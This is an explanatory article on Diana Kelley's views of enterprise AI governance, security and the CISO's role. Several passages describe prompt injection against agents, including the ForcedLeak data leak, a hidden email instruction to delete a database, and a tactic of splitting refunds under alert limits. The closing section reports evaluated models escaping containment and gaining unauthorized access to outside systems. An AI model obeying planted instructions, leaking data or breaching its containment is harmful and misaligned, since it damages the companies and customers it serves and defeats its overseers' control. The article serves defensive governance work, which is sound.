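# Diana Kelley on enterprise AI governance, responsible AI and regulation

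## Who is Diana Kelley, and where does she place security in responsible AI?

Diana Kelley is a US security executive who speaks and writes about how organizations should govern the AI they build and use. Since August 2025 she has been chief information security officer (CISO) of Noma Security, an AI security company. Her public record is mostly interviews, conference talks and trade-press columns.

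AI governance means the rules, roles, checks and records by which an organization decides how it builds, buys and uses AI. Kelley explained it more practically in an interview with CIO Influence, saying that a company must know what AI it has, where it runs, who uses it and how it interacts with the company's data. Responsible AI is the goal of making AI safe, secure, fair, private, transparent and accountable, and also the name for company programs that pursue it. The phrase largely replaced "AI ethics". A researcher who spoke to Tufts Now for *How Do We Make Sure AI Is Fair, Safe, and Secure?* (2026) traces the change to big technology companies, which moved the work out of their research divisions and expected the people doing it to build more and publish less. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through tools, accounts or other software, whereas a plain chatbot only produces text.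 Kelley wrote in *Agentic AI* (2026) that anyone who would not give an intern their credentials, payment data and production access should not give them to an agent without understanding the risk.

Kelley has spent almost four decades in computing and security. She was a general manager at Symantec, global executive security adviser at IBM Security and cybersecurity field chief technology officer at Microsoft, according to Digital IT News' *Noma Security Adds Proven Leaders to Executive Team*. She recalled on Alice's podcast episode *Your LLM Has No Idea What It's Doing* that her interest in AI began at IBM, when her team trained Watson, the system that had won *Jeopardy!*, to work as a security analyst. The team struggled to teach it context, such as whether "salting the hash" referred to food or cryptography. She next worked on AI at Microsoft, which adopted a set of AI principles in 2018.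 Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) lists "privacy and security" among them, alongside fairness and transparency. In 2023 she became CISO of Protect AI, an AI security vendor. Palo Alto Networks bought that company in the summer of 2025, and Kelley moved to Noma, another AI security vendor, because she expected startups to solve much of AI's security problem.

Kelley's view of security predates her work on AI. In the 1990s, at a startup with nine offices around the world, she set up a file server to distribute software patches without understanding how to secure it, and an intruder broke in. In CyberArk's *Securing Data Amid the AI Gold Rush* (2023), she said the experience taught her that technology helps humanity "when it's used right", which includes protecting it from criminals. She applied the same view to AI. While at Microsoft, she was already calling for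 AI tools "that we can trust", in an interview summarized in G5 Cyber Security's *Ethical Guidelines for AI, Machine Learning Development*. In the CyberArk interview, she set aside the question of sentient machines and focused on the more immediate task of making sure that "the narrower AI is used in a responsible, reliable, and ethical way".

### Compliance, risk management and security

Shortly before speaking at Compliance Week's national conference in April 2024, Kelley told the trade publication, which covers compliance and audit, how she relates security, compliance and risk management. She defined compliance as meeting or exceeding a standard. Risk management, she said, includes deciding on the best approach, "and we need both". She considers security and compliance different practices but sees them "working closely together".

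A company would need both. A standard applies to thousands of companies, so it can't be tailored to the systems each one runs. In her January 2024 column, *A CISO's perspective on how to understand and address AI risk*, Kelley expects a company to scan a PDF that arrives by email before anyone opens it, but points out that few companies scan the machine-learning models they download, even though a model can execute code and often runs with high privileges. A company could satisfy a standard that omitted model scanning and still load a malicious model. Risk management involves noticing that gap and deciding what to do about it. But a company that relied only on its own judgement would have no outside measure of whether that judgement was sound.

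Kelley advises businesses to build security into their AI systems, ideally from the start, and to have engineering, compliance, development and operations write a plan together before launch. The security program should then enable the transparency, record-keeping, risk assessments and audits that regulations require.

The order matters because early security work produces much of what an auditor will later ask for. Threat modeling, in which a team works out in advance how a system might be misused or fail, produces a risk assessment. An inventory of a system's components helps the security team find vulnerable parts and shows an auditor where the training data came from. In her December 2024 LinuxInsider article, *How To Secure AI With MLSecOps*, Kelley described that inventory as a key document for governance and compliance. A team that starts security work after launch has to reconstruct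 all of this information, and some of it may be impossible to recover.

Her job at the time probably made the joint plan look easier than it is. She told Silicon Republic, in *The role of cybersecurity in AI system development* (2024), that she ran Protect AI's security program and managed its compliance and its checks on suppliers. In a large bank, separate departments may handle these functions.

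By the time of the Alice podcast, recorded after the sale of Protect AI, she was also less sure that anyone could delay a launch. In the 1990s a business might occasionally release a new web feature. Now employees build apps and agents every day, and stopping each one for a conversation "is pretty difficult", so she put more weight on visibility and continuous monitoring. In the same interview she still told CISOs to threat-model a specific project with its owner and to bring executives a fix and a timetable, but planning before launch depends on the security team knowing that a launch is coming.

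Kelley gave a keynote at the conference on 3 April 2024. Appel (2024), who covered it for Compliance Week, wrote that its main takeaway was that AI tools need compliance, especially generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. "When we opt for more compliance, it will benefit AI," Kelley told the audience, who worked in compliance themselves. She observed that chatbots can seem accurate and that their answers are often convincing. Only the opening of Appel's report is public, and it doesn't include how Kelley got from convincing answers to a need for compliance or which rules she had in mind.

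She had described the underlying problem more fully to CyberArk ten months earlier. Someone who asks a broadly trained chatbot a question they cannot answer themselves has no way to check the reply. She dislikes the word "hallucination" for wrong replies because it makes the algorithm sound sentient when the information is simply inaccurate. Watson had been easier to trust because it covered one well-defined field, in which her team could train it and make sure it was accurate. On the Alice podcast she added that in some research, people who disagreed with an AI system about how to classify something came to accept the system's answer. If that is right, a user's own judgment of an answer is a weak safeguard, and checks by other people are worth more. It is less clear whether compliance checks would catch wrong answers, since a company can keep complete records of a chatbot's answers even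 when they are wrong.

### MLSecOps

To build security in, Kelley recommends MLSecOps, short for machine learning security operations. It applies security practices throughout a machine-learning system's life, from data collection through training and deployment to monitoring. In *MLSecOps*, a January 2025 column, Kelley explained the name by analogy with DevSecOps. Software companies combined development and operations into DevOps, then added security to make DevSecOps. MLSecOps likewise adds security to MLOps, the practice of deploying and maintaining machine-learning models.

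She thinks DevSecOps alone is not enough because models, unlike ordinary software, keep retraining on new data. An attacker who can alter the data can alter the model without touching its code. Continual retraining is more typical of fraud detectors than of large language models, which developers usually release in fixed versions, but language models are vulnerable through the text they process while in use. Attackers can also hide malicious code in a finished model's file, making the model a Trojan horse for whoever deploys it.

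Kelley's LinuxInsider article divides MLSecOps into five categories:

- weaknesses in the AI software supply chain;
- model provenance, meaning the history of a model and its data;
- governance, risk and compliance;
- "trusted AI";
- adversarial machine learning, the study of inputs that deceive a model.

The scheme is more Protect AI's than Kelley's. Ian Swanson, the company's co-founder and chief executive, listed the same five pillars in Snyk's *The Five Pillars of MLSecOps with Ian Swanson*. The company also presents The MLSecOps Podcast, which Kelley has often hosted, according to the notes to its episode *AI Beyond the Hype*.

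Kelley's list includes much of responsible AI in MLSecOps, a security discipline, even goals that most people would not think of as security. She puts transparency, explainability, fairness and the reduction of bias under "trusted AI". Under governance, she asks for regular bias audits of models that make high-risk decisions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also uses the term MLSecOps, but defines it as protecting the confidentiality, integrity, availability and traceability of data, software and models, and does not include fairness.

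### One characteristic among seven

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) arranges things the other way round. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide, now under revision, and its chapter on trustworthiness, *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system:

- valid and reliable: it does what its intended use requires, and goes on doing it;
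- safe: it does not endanger life, health, property or the environment;
- secure and resilient: it keeps out unauthorized users, and it withstands or recovers from attacks and unexpected events;
- accountable and transparent: people who deal with it can get information about it and its outputs, and someone answers for the results;
- explainable and interpretable: people can learn how it reached an output and what the output means;
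- privacy-enhanced: it protects anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over their data;
- fair, with harmful bias managed.

NIST treats validity and reliability as the base for the other characteristics of trustworthy AI, and accountability and transparency as relevant to all of them. It does not give security a similar role, but it says that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest characteristic, so strength in the others cannot make up for poor security.

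Kelley's best example of how security supports the other characteristics is in her TechNadu interview, *Three Controls To Curb Shadow AI, Impact of Indirect Prompt Injection*. An attacker edits a drug company's stored documents so that its mission statement commits the firm to "making all of our customers sick". A language model drafts a press release from those documents, and the communications staff assume the text is accurate. The company's reputation suffers even though the model worked normally, because the data it used had been altered. Tampering during training would affect the model itself, since at that stage, as Kelley put it, data "becomes the behavior of the model".

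On the Alice podcast, Kelley explains that the software around a chatbot combines the developer's instructions, the user's question, the earlier conversation and any retrieved documents into a single block of text, the context window. The model cannot tell which parts are trusted instructions. So if a rule about privacy or equal treatment exists only as an instruction in that block, it competes with any text an attacker inserts. Kelley concludes that developers cannot build reliable guardrails inside the model and must put them around it. A speaker in *The AI Security Landscape*, a presentation from the research organization FAR.AI, similarly argues that "you can't be safe if you're not secure", because anyone who gains access to an AI system can fairly easily remove many of its safety mitigations.

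None of this helps when the data is intact but flawed. Suppose a bank trains a lending model on its past decisions, and its loan officers used to turn down applicants from one district more often than their finances warranted. The model will learn that pattern even if the bank restricts access to the data, logs every query and has never had a breach. NIST lists "highly secure but unfair systems" among undesirable outcomes and notes that bias can occur without any intent to discriminate. A system whose predictions are roughly balanced across demographic groups can still be unfair, for example if it is inaccessible to people with disabilities. Someone has to decide what fairness requires in each use, and a CISO has no special training for that.

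Kelley asks for more than security. Her August 2024 article, *Why LLMs Are Just the Tip of the AI Security Iceberg*, recommends policies that cover "security, bias, and fairness" together, and the LinuxInsider article recommends fairness audits. Neither gives a standard to audit against. Her January 2024 column sorts AI risk into technical, operational, regulatory and reputational kinds. Under operational risk, it mentions that a company might face "accusations of discrimination", but it does not discuss the harm to the person discriminated against, such as a rejected borrower. NIST's framework covers risks to individuals and society as well as to organizations. Kelley was writing for security professionals, which may explain her emphasis.

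Fairness fits better under a distinction Kelley draws in her CyberArk interview between intentional failures, which an attacker causes, and unintended ones, which come from poor design or incomplete testing. She cites researchers who put tape on a stop sign to imitate graffiti, the sort of everyday wear that could mislead a self-driving car with no attacker involved. The lending model would also count as an unintended failure. The researcher in Tufts Now reasons similarly that if an algorithm disproportionately harms a disadvantaged group, its designers presumably did not intend that and need to fix it. Bias is then a defect that the testing Kelley wants before launch could find. But this works only if the designers meant to be fair and can say what fair would look like. If the unfair result suits the business, the system is working as intended and security reviewers have no reason to object.

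## What does she say a company should do to govern its AI?

Kelley's advice starts with the AI that a company doesn't know it has. Shadow AI is the use of AI tools at work without the organization's approval or knowledge, as when an analyst pastes customer records into a personal chatbot account. She gave TechNadu three controls to curb it before it spreads:

1. approved tools that meet the needs of the business as well as those of the security team;
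2. a clear written policy, with training;
3. software that discovers and monitors where people use AI, together with guardrails, which are limits on what an AI system may take in, say or do.

The interview probably took place between 4 August 2025 and April 2026. TechNadu published it without a date but introduced Kelley as Noma's CISO, an appointment that *Noma Security Strengthens Leadership Team with Key Appointments* (2025) reported on 4 August 2025. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, quoted the interview when it advertised her talk at its AI summit "this April", which must mean April 2026.

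Kelley favors approved tools because she thinks employees who have a reliable one are far less likely to turn to questionable consumer apps. She assumes that most people break the rules to get work done. On the Alice podcast, she said that some adopt AI "because their boss told them to". Interviews by Amazon Web Services (AWS) with 154 executives at 128 organizations support her. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* that some of those organizations still put a few days' work through reviews meant for six-month IT programs. If a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. An approved tool therefore has to be quick to obtain as well as good. AWS sells AI services, so it has a commercial interest in fast approval.

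Kelley told Compliance Week in 2024 that businesses should work out which regulations apply to them and write usage policies before adopting AI. She told TechNadu that they should also train employees to understand the risks and give them written guidance they can look up later. In CIO Influence's *Interview with Diana Kelley*, she called empathy an overlooked security skill. She said a good security team puts itself in the position of a developer racing to meet a deadline and shows that developer how to stay within policy.

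A company needs to discover and monitor AI use because it can't tell from a policy alone who is ignoring it. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) suggests looking at network traffic, browser records, sign-on logs and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Kelley said the goal was to "shine a light" on AI use so that a company can govern it without blocking innovation.

She also observed that generative AI adoption "is happening from the top down", faster than with earlier business technology and often before a company has guardrails or a proper way to adopt tools. On the Alice podcast she explained that chief executives could suddenly try these systems themselves and companies feared falling behind competitors. This makes shadow AI harder to control. An employee whose manager says to use AI may reasonably take that as approval, so policy and training have to reach managers too.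 The technical barrier has also gone. Randolph Barr, CISO of Cequence Security, told SecureWorld's *Shadow AI's Next Act* (2026) that launching an application used to require engineering or IT, but now "anyone with a browser can wire up an agent over lunch".

### The AI inventory

An AI inventory is a maintained record of an organization's AI systems, models and datasets, with their owners and uses. In September 2025 Kelley told Security magazine that companies adopting agents should start with "a full inventory of all of the AI in use". Much of the work on agents was still experimental, so she thought it was a good time to build the inventory and ask business owners what they wanted to achieve. She told CIO Influence that companies should make the inventory a standing report to the risk committee. Without it, she said, "the risk reporting you show the board is woefully incomplete".

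A company needs this inventory to apply its policies. For example, if it allows health data only in approved systems, it has to know which systems receive that data, including the AI features that vendors add to software the company already uses. Kelley pointed out that vendors don't always disclose those features. Without an inventory, the company relies on each employee to notice them.

In August 2026 Kelley told SecureWorld that security teams need to see what AI is running, what it can access and what it is doing. A company can list the first two, but an agent's behavior changes from one task to the next, so someone has to monitor the agent in use.

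A bill of materials is more detailed. It lists the components of one system, while the inventory covers the whole company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) traces the idea to the software bill of materials, a formal record of a program's components and their supply chain. Radanliev et al. (2026) define the AI version as a "structured, machine-readable inventory" of all the AI-related assets in an analytic pipeline. If a company learns that someone has tampered with a public dataset, bills of materials can show which of its models were trained on it, and the inventory can show who uses those models.

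Kelley's explicit remarks to CIO Influence and Security magazine are about the company-wide inventory. The component inventory in her LinuxInsider article comes close to a bill of materials. She also told TechNadu, more generally, that companies should keep data pipelines "fully documented, versioned, and monitored". The person at Protect AI who presented an "AI Bill of Materials" by name was its co-founder and president, Daryan Dehghanpisheh, in a talk described in the company's *Revolutionizing AI Security with an AI Bill of Materials (AI-BOM)*.

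### Checks from training to use

Because training data shapes how a model behaves, Kelley wants AI-specific checks on it. A wrong entry in a payroll database may produce one wrong payslip, and a clerk can correct it. A model that has learned from altered records may make mistakes in many new cases, and correcting the records afterwards doesn't correct the model. Her checks therefore begin before training:

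- **Before a company takes data in**, it verifies the integrity of the source and the data's lineage, meaning where the data came from and how it has changed.
- **During training**, it uses checksums and baselines to catch tampering or drift. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, which changes if the file does. A baseline is a record of what is normal.
- **Before launch**, it red-teams the model, which means attacking it with manipulated inputs to see how it responds.
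- **After launch**, it monitors the system at runtime, while people are using it.

A checksum shows only that a file hasn't changed since someone computed the value. If an attacker poisoned the data before then, the checksum will still match, so the source check is very important. The training checks matter most to companies that train or adapt their own models. A company that rents a chatbot usually can't inspect its training data, but it can check the documents it allows the chatbot to retrieve.

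Kelley described a limit of red-teaming on the Alice podcast. A developer can test a website for certain known flaws, fix them and be sure they are gone. But a language model's output varies, so a guardrail may stop the same malicious prompt a thousand times and fail on the next attempt. Her point is consistent with basic probability, since a prompt that gets through once in a thousand independent attempts on average still has about a 37 percent chance of never getting through in a thousand tests. She still recommends red-teaming, but says it only helps a company manage the unknown "a little better".

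Runtime monitoring is meant to catch what testing missed. Kelley told TechNadu that a burst of never-before-seen prompts may mean someone is probing the system. Unexpected data in answers may point to a compromised document store, and answers that benefit an attacker, such as ones with malicious links, may mean someone has poisoned the data. To avoid swamping analysts, she suggests scoring alerts by risk and learning over time what "normal" looks like.

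Agents make that last step difficult. Geller (2026) reported in *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* that the lack of baselines makes it harder for companies to secure agents. An agent can do the same job in different ways, so an unusual sequence of actions may be an attack or legitimate work.

### An intern with the company's credentials

Kelley warns against giving an agent access that one wouldn't give an intern. In her 2026 talk abstract, she wrote that agents act across tools and data "with delegated authority", meaning they use permissions someone has given them.

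An agent is riskier than the intern in one respect, because it might carry out a harmful instruction that most interns would ask someone about first. Kelley described to TechNadu an AI email manager that receives a routine-looking message with a hidden instruction to delete the customer database. If the recipient's account has enough privileges, the agent could delete the database.

Markovic reports that AWS makes a similar comparison, advising companies to treat an agent like a new hire on probation, with human approval at the start and more autonomy once the agent proves reliable. But months of handling ordinary customers well show little about how an agent would handle an attacker.

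Noma's researchers found a real case, which they named ForcedLeak. As Kelley told it on the Alice podcast, they put hidden instructions into a web form that an agent later read. The agent took sensitive data from a Salesforce customer database and sent it in a request to a website. The data could be sent only because Salesforce still trusted a web address it no longer owned, which a researcher had registered. Keeping the list of trusted sites up to date would have stopped the leak, even if the agent had still followed the instructions.

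The following example is invented. A retailer uses an agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders and issue refunds. The agent normally pays about 200 refunds a day, averaging $40 each, or about $8,000 in total.

| Control | What the retailer sets |
|---|---|
| Inventory entry | Owner: head of customer service. Model: rented from an outside vendor. Data: emails and order history. Connected tools: order database and payment service. |
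| Permissions | The agent has its own login. It can read orders and refund the original card, but cannot edit or delete records. |
| Policy limits | The agent may refund up to $100 per order. An employee must approve anything larger. |
| Monitoring alerts | The security team gets an alert if the agent tries to pay a different card, or if daily refunds exceed $12,000. |

Suppose an email contains hidden instructions for the agent to send $900 to a new card. The model may follow them, but the payment service blocks the payment and the security team gets an alert. The limit works because it is in the payment software, outside the model, where Kelley says guardrails belong.

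A patient attacker could avoid detection by making thirty false claims of $90 each. Each claim would stay under the refund limit, and together they would bring the day's total to only $10,700, which wouldn't set off the alert. Fifty such claims would bring it to $12,500 and set off the alert. The retailer could lower the threshold, but then it would get false alarms after Christmas, when many customers return presents. These controls also mainly protect the retailer's money. No alert goes off if the agent wrongly refuses a refund, so the retailer would have to monitor refusals as well.

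### Does the advice work?

Shadow AI can cause harm without an outside attacker. On 5 May 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania discovered that someone had handled customers' private information with an unauthorized AI application. Its parent company, CB Financial Services (2026), disclosed this as a material cybersecurity incident. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, presumes that a bank employee was responsible. The incident does not show which of Kelley's controls would have prevented it.

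Shadow AI is also common. In Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report, 67 percent of AI users on company devices used non-corporate accounts, according to Data Privacy + Security Insider's *Shadow AI Continues to Expose Company IP* (2026). This suggests that approved tools may not be enough, since employees can use an approved product through a personal account.

Verizon's report also ranked shadow AI third among insiders' non-malicious actions, with its share up fourfold in a year. Security Boulevard's *The AI Governance Gap* (2026) reports that regular AI use tripled over the same year, from 15 to 45 percent of employees. Much of the rise may therefore reflect more people using AI. Verizon examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, according to ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026), but the shadow AI ranking comes from data-loss-prevention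 software, which flags sensitive data leaving a company. The ranking therefore counts risky actions, many of which may have done no damage.

Companies also underestimate how much AI they have. ThreatDown, part of the security company Malwarebytes, found that 74 percent of organizations ran more AI tools than they expected, a figure Kelley cited to SecureWorld. Pathlock, which sells access-security software, surveyed 286 IT, compliance and security decision-makers in May 2026, and 51 percent weren't confident that they knew about every agent in their systems. Both results support keeping an inventory, though both companies profit from concern about hidden AI.

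The most detailed evidence on missing controls comes from IBM (2026), which sponsored and analyzed a study by the Ponemon Institute of 602 organizations that suffered breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. Emerging Europe's account gives the main governance results:

- 43 percent reported security incidents involving shadow AI, up from 20 percent the year before.
- 68 percent had no finished AI governance policy: 35 percent had none at all and 33 percent were still writing one.
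- 29 percent regularly audited for unapproved AI, down from 34 percent.
- 30 percent trained employees on AI risks, down from 36 percent.

Ponemon studied a different group of organizations each year, so the rise in shadow AI incidents doesn't show that controls weakened or that any one company got worse. Every organization in the study had suffered a breach. To learn whether policies or monitoring prevent breaches, researchers would need to include similar companies that avoided them.

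The access-control figures look stronger. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports that 92 percent of organizations with an AI-related breach lacked proper AI access controls, while about 60 percent of the whole sample did not report using access controls on AI models and data. The gap fits Kelley's warning about giving agents too much access, but having "proper" controls is a stricter test than having any controls, and people whose AI systems have just been breached are likely to judge their controls harshly.

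The cost figures have a similar weakness, because companies with a lot of shadow AI may be badly run in other ways that also make breaches expensive. IBM's *2025 Cost of a Data Breach Report* linked high levels of shadow AI to an extra $670,000 per breach. In the 2026 study, breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, against $4.99 million for all breaches. The evidence makes Kelley's controls look sensible, but it doesn't show that they reduce harm.

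Kelley's employer, Noma, sells AI discovery, red-teaming and runtime protection, and Protect AI also sold AI security products. Noma therefore has a commercial interest in much of what she recommends for finding, testing and monitoring AI. This concern applies less to approved tools, written policies and training, which a company can provide without Noma.

The best independent support for Kelley's advice comes from NIST (2026), which doesn't sell security products. In a discussion paper for a May 2026 working session, it proposed an inventory of the tools each agent can use, the minimum necessary access, transaction limits, human approval for high-risk actions, and monitoring for unexpected behavior. These controls are close to Kelley's list, which makes it less likely that her advice is purely commercial. The paper is a proposal for comment and doesn't test whether the controls work. Some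 of the controls also cost little to try. The retailer in the example could cap refunds in the payment software it already has.

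## Who does she think should answer for AI risk, and what is the CISO's part?

A refund limit only works if someone at the retailer sets it, checks it and has the authority to change it. Kelley thinks companies often go wrong here. When TechNadu asked her what helps data scientists, engineers and CISOs govern AI together, she said joint governance often breaks down because the people involved "don't share the same process or goals", and seldom because they lack tools.

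Suppose an insurer builds a model that sorts claims into those it can pay at once and those an employee should investigate. The data scientists want accuracy, the claims department wants faster payments, and the security team wants to keep medical records from leaking. Each team could do its own job well while nobody checks the training data for errors, because the data scientists and the claims department each assume the other did it. Better data-checking software wouldn't help if neither team thought running it was its job.

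Kelley gave no cases or figures to support this diagnosis, though it is easier to believe from someone whose employer sells tools. Kolsky (2026) cites a July survey of more than 300 cybersecurity executives in *The Unsung Heroes of the AI Paradigm Shift*. Only 12 percent of the US CISOs reported being fully aligned with their company's leadership on how much AI risk to accept. That fits Kelley's point about goals, although "fully aligned" is a demanding test. But fewer than half of the executives knew all the agents on their networks or controlled what company data those agents could reach. Companies can't oversee agents they don't know about, so missing tools probably matter more than Kelley's remark implies.

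### Writing down who does what

Kelley's remedy starts with a common playbook for data science, engineering, business, legal, privacy and security staff. They agree on goals and how to measure them, then answer four questions and document the answers in advance. The table pairs her questions with answers the insurer might choose.

| Kelley's question | The insurer's answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns data quality checks? | The claims data manager, who checks 200 records a month and reports the error rate. |
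| Who signs off on deployment? | The head of claims, after a review. |
| Who monitors for drift in production? | The lead data scientist, who compares each week's share of investigated claims with the share in testing. |
| What counts as misalignment? | The model flags claims because of where customers live, or flags more than 15 percent of all claims. |

Drift is a gradual change in a model's behavior or in the data it receives. AI safety researchers usually use "misalignment" to mean that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Kelley uses the word more broadly, to mean that a system departs from its intended behavior or from company policy.

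The definition of misalignment is probably the hardest answer to agree on, because each department worries about a different failure. The insurer's lawyers worry about discrimination, and the claims department about slow payments. If the share of flagged claims rises from 10 to 14 percent after a flood, the model may be failing or customers may be submitting more doubtful claims. With a threshold, the data scientist knows when to raise the alarm, even if the cause is still unclear. A threshold is also easier to agree on before launch, when nobody yet has a bad result to explain.

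Agents make it harder to name an owner. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Through the CISO Lens* (2026), security leaders at three meetings in May and June 2026 discussed, without resolving, whether an agent is an asset, an extension of the person who created it, or something that needs new rules. The answer affects who takes the blame. An analyst who built an agent over lunch answers for everything it does if it is an extension of its creator, but the analyst's department answers for it if it is a company asset.

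A company also needs evidence of what an agent did. In a February survey of 300 enterprise leaders by Arkose Labs, a fraud-prevention vendor, only 26 percent were very confident they could prove an agent had caused an incident (Stojan, 2026, *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?*). A company could therefore have a named owner for every agent and still be unable to tell whether that owner's agent did the damage.

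### The go/no-go review

Kelley wants a visible checkpoint, a "go/no-go" review, before a model enters production. Business, legal, privacy, security, engineering and data science should "each have a real say" in it. At the insurer, a privacy officer might notice that the model reads medical notes it doesn't need. The data scientists could remove the notes and retest the model in a few days. After launch, the same change would disrupt claims in progress, and the model would already have processed customers' records.

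She also wants the departments to share credit for success. Security leaders should value a system's reliability as much as reduced risk, and data scientists should recognize that a model's performance "includes safety and compliance". Otherwise, a security chief whose bonus depends only on avoiding breaches can protect it by voting no in the review, while a data scientist whose bonus depends only on accuracy will treat every objection as a delay. Kelley doesn't name a metric that would suit both, but the insurer could count the claims it settles correctly and on time and subtract any that involve a privacy breach.

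Shared credit can also let individuals avoid blame. The consulting firm Deloitte warns that "shared responsibility shouldn't mean ambiguous accountability". Kelley's four questions help prevent this, because a department head can share the credit for a good launch and still be the only person accountable for bad data.

Kelley didn't tell TechNadu who decides when the reviewers disagree. A "real say" could mean a veto, a vote or a hearing. If each of the six functions had a veto and independently objected to one project in ten, together they would block about 47 percent of projects. Real reviewers would often object to the same weak projects, so the share would be lower, but vetoes would still stop many launches. With a majority vote, five departments could overrule a lawyer who correctly said the model was illegal. A single executive who hears everyone and decides avoids both problems, but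 may favor the department that brings in the revenue.

Her other remarks suggest that executives should answer for AI risk. On the Alice podcast she advised CISOs to bring executives a fix and a timetable, which makes sense only if executives make the final decision. In her September 2025 interview with Security magazine, she recommended "clear escalation paths" for trial deployments of agents but didn't say who should handle the problems that are escalated. In March 2026 Kelley published a column on who is in charge when AI agents join the workforce. According to its one-line summary, what happens with AI "still rests with human beings". On that view, a company can't blame the agent, but it still has to decide which person is responsible.

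The review also can't extend from one claims model to every agent that employees build in a day, because six departments would have to meet about each one. Kelley has said that stopping each agent for a conversation is difficult. A company would have to reserve the full review for its riskiest systems, and someone would have to decide which those are.

### What the CISO does

Kelley described two versions of the CISO's job to CIO Influence. Some companies leave the CISO little operational work beyond threat hunting and the security operations center, the team that watches for attacks. Other departments run compliance, staff training, vendor checks and control of employees' accounts, while the CISO becomes a strategist who advises on risk and talks to the board. Other companies give the CISO nearly all of this work, which makes the job more like "a chief operating officer for security". She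 considers neither version right or wrong, because companies differ in culture, maturity and appetite for risk.

She expects AI to change the job in both kinds of company. As automation and other departments take over more daily work, she thinks companies will expect CISOs to advise on AI risk governance, validate that the AI used for security is trustworthy, and prepare for attackers who use AI. The word "advise" suggests that the CISO tells other executives about the risk of a claims model but doesn't own the model or decide alone whether to launch it. The CISO is more directly responsible for AI that the security team itself uses, and can hardly blame another department if that AI labels a real attack a false alarm.

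This division leaves a CISO with little authority in a company that wants only an adviser. The CISO can warn the head of claims that a model is dangerous, and the launch can go ahead anyway. If a breach follows, customers and regulators may ask why the CISO didn't stop it. Kelley told Security magazine that trust requires openness about "who remains accountable", but a company can be open about an arrangement that is unfair to its CISO.

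### Getting the board's attention

Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, quotes Kelley as saying that AI "has prompted organizations to make security a standing agenda item". In her view, decades of breaches and compliance mandates had not fully achieved this. Lee presents the remark as news that CISOs finally have a seat at the board table, but the words he quotes don't mention boards. He doesn't give the remark's date or source.

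Surveys support the broader claim that boards hear from CISOs often. IANS Research's *Using AI to Turn Security Metrics into Board-Ready Insights* (2026), based on surveys of more than 663 CISOs and a number of directors, reports that 95 percent of CISOs briefed their boards regularly. The publisher Foundry found that 95 percent of top security leaders engage with the board several times a month, up from 85 percent in 2023, according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social, which gives no sample size. Few boards meet that often, so Foundry's figure must include emails and informal conversations. AI may not have caused the rise, since new rules and large breaches could have had the same effect.

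These surveys measure how often CISOs talk to boards, not who holds authority over AI. IANS adds that the briefings often center on compliance rather than strategic risk. Kelley would prefer them to focus on business risk. In CSO Online's *AI may finally unlock the cyber budgets CISOs have wanted for years* (2026), she lists poisoned data, hidden instructions and agents "taking rogue actions" as business risks, and calls the subject "a risk conversation about how the business is making decisions". The insurer's CISO could follow this advice by reporting what share of claims the model decides and how many of those decisions an employee checks. Directors would learn much more about the business from these figures than from a count of blocked attacks.

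Kelley wants the risk committee to see an AI inventory. The board also needs to know which AI decisions belong to it. SecureWorld's *The AI Reckoning* advises boards to define which topics go to the full board, which go to a committee and which are operational. It tells CISOs to propose the committee's agenda, including security reviews of major vendors. That gives a CISO without formal authority some influence over what the directors discuss.

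More attention from the board may not mean more caution. Amid surging enthusiasm for AI among corporate leaders, Jen Gennai, who founded and led responsible AI at Google, told a conference that there was "a lot of movement, but a lack of AI governance" (Compliance Week, *CW AI event*). A board that discusses AI every month may mostly ask why the company isn't adopting it faster. Ian Thornton-Trump, CISO of the security company Inversion6, doubts that AI will even bring CISOs bigger budgets. He told CSO Online that "waving the flag of AI is the wrong answer", because directors also have to weigh fraud, geopolitical instability and rising costs. He advises CISOs to present a plan that still works if they get only part of the money they ask for.

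### Should compliance lead?

A company could avoid some of these disputes by putting one department in charge. Compliance is a natural candidate because its staff already track the rules that apply to each part of the business, keep records and deal with auditors. Experts at a June 2024 summit for compliance professionals warned that tracking regulations can be "a hot mess" without proper organization and collaboration, Compliance Week reported. A compliance chief could provide that organization for AI and, unlike the head of claims, has no sales target that depends on the launch.

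Kelley told a compliance audience in 2024 that AI would benefit from more compliance, but she was praising the practice, and it doesn't follow that the compliance department should be in charge. As her example of unscanned models suggests, a department that works from the rules may miss whatever the rules omit. Compliance also isn't a neutral judge of AI, because teams that use it would have to review their own systems, as security teams would if the CISO led. More than half of compliance teams were using or piloting AI applications, and some were developing agents, according to Compliance Week's September 2025 summary of a Moody's report.

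### Should the CISO be able to stop a deployment?

Others want the CISO to have more power than Kelley describes. An article on the business site SandHill argues that CISOs must lead AI governance because they know where systems break and how attackers think. It rejects shared control: "You can't kick this to a committee".

Kolsky, who advises boards at Constellation Research, makes a narrower proposal. The CEO and the board set risk thresholds and escalation rules in advance, and the CISO has "a defined right to pause" any AI deployment that exceeds those thresholds. The CISO could pause a deployment if, for example, the company can't reliably identify an agent, the agent has more privileges than the company approved, or nobody can observe or reverse its actions. The pause lasts until the company fixes the problem or explicitly accepts the risk. Cancelling a deployment permanently usually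 remains a wider executive decision.

Kolsky draws on incidents that two AI companies made public in July 2026. OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had chained together several vulnerabilities, reached the public internet and compromised outside infrastructure. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs and found three in which models gained unauthorized access to real systems. Kolsky blames weak containment and access controls more than uncontrollable models, and thinks a CISO with the power to intervene could have contained much of this earlier. All the incidents happened while AI developers were testing their models' abilities, so they are weak evidence of how often an insurer would need to pause a claims model, but they do show why a company might not want to wait for six departments to meet before pausing one.

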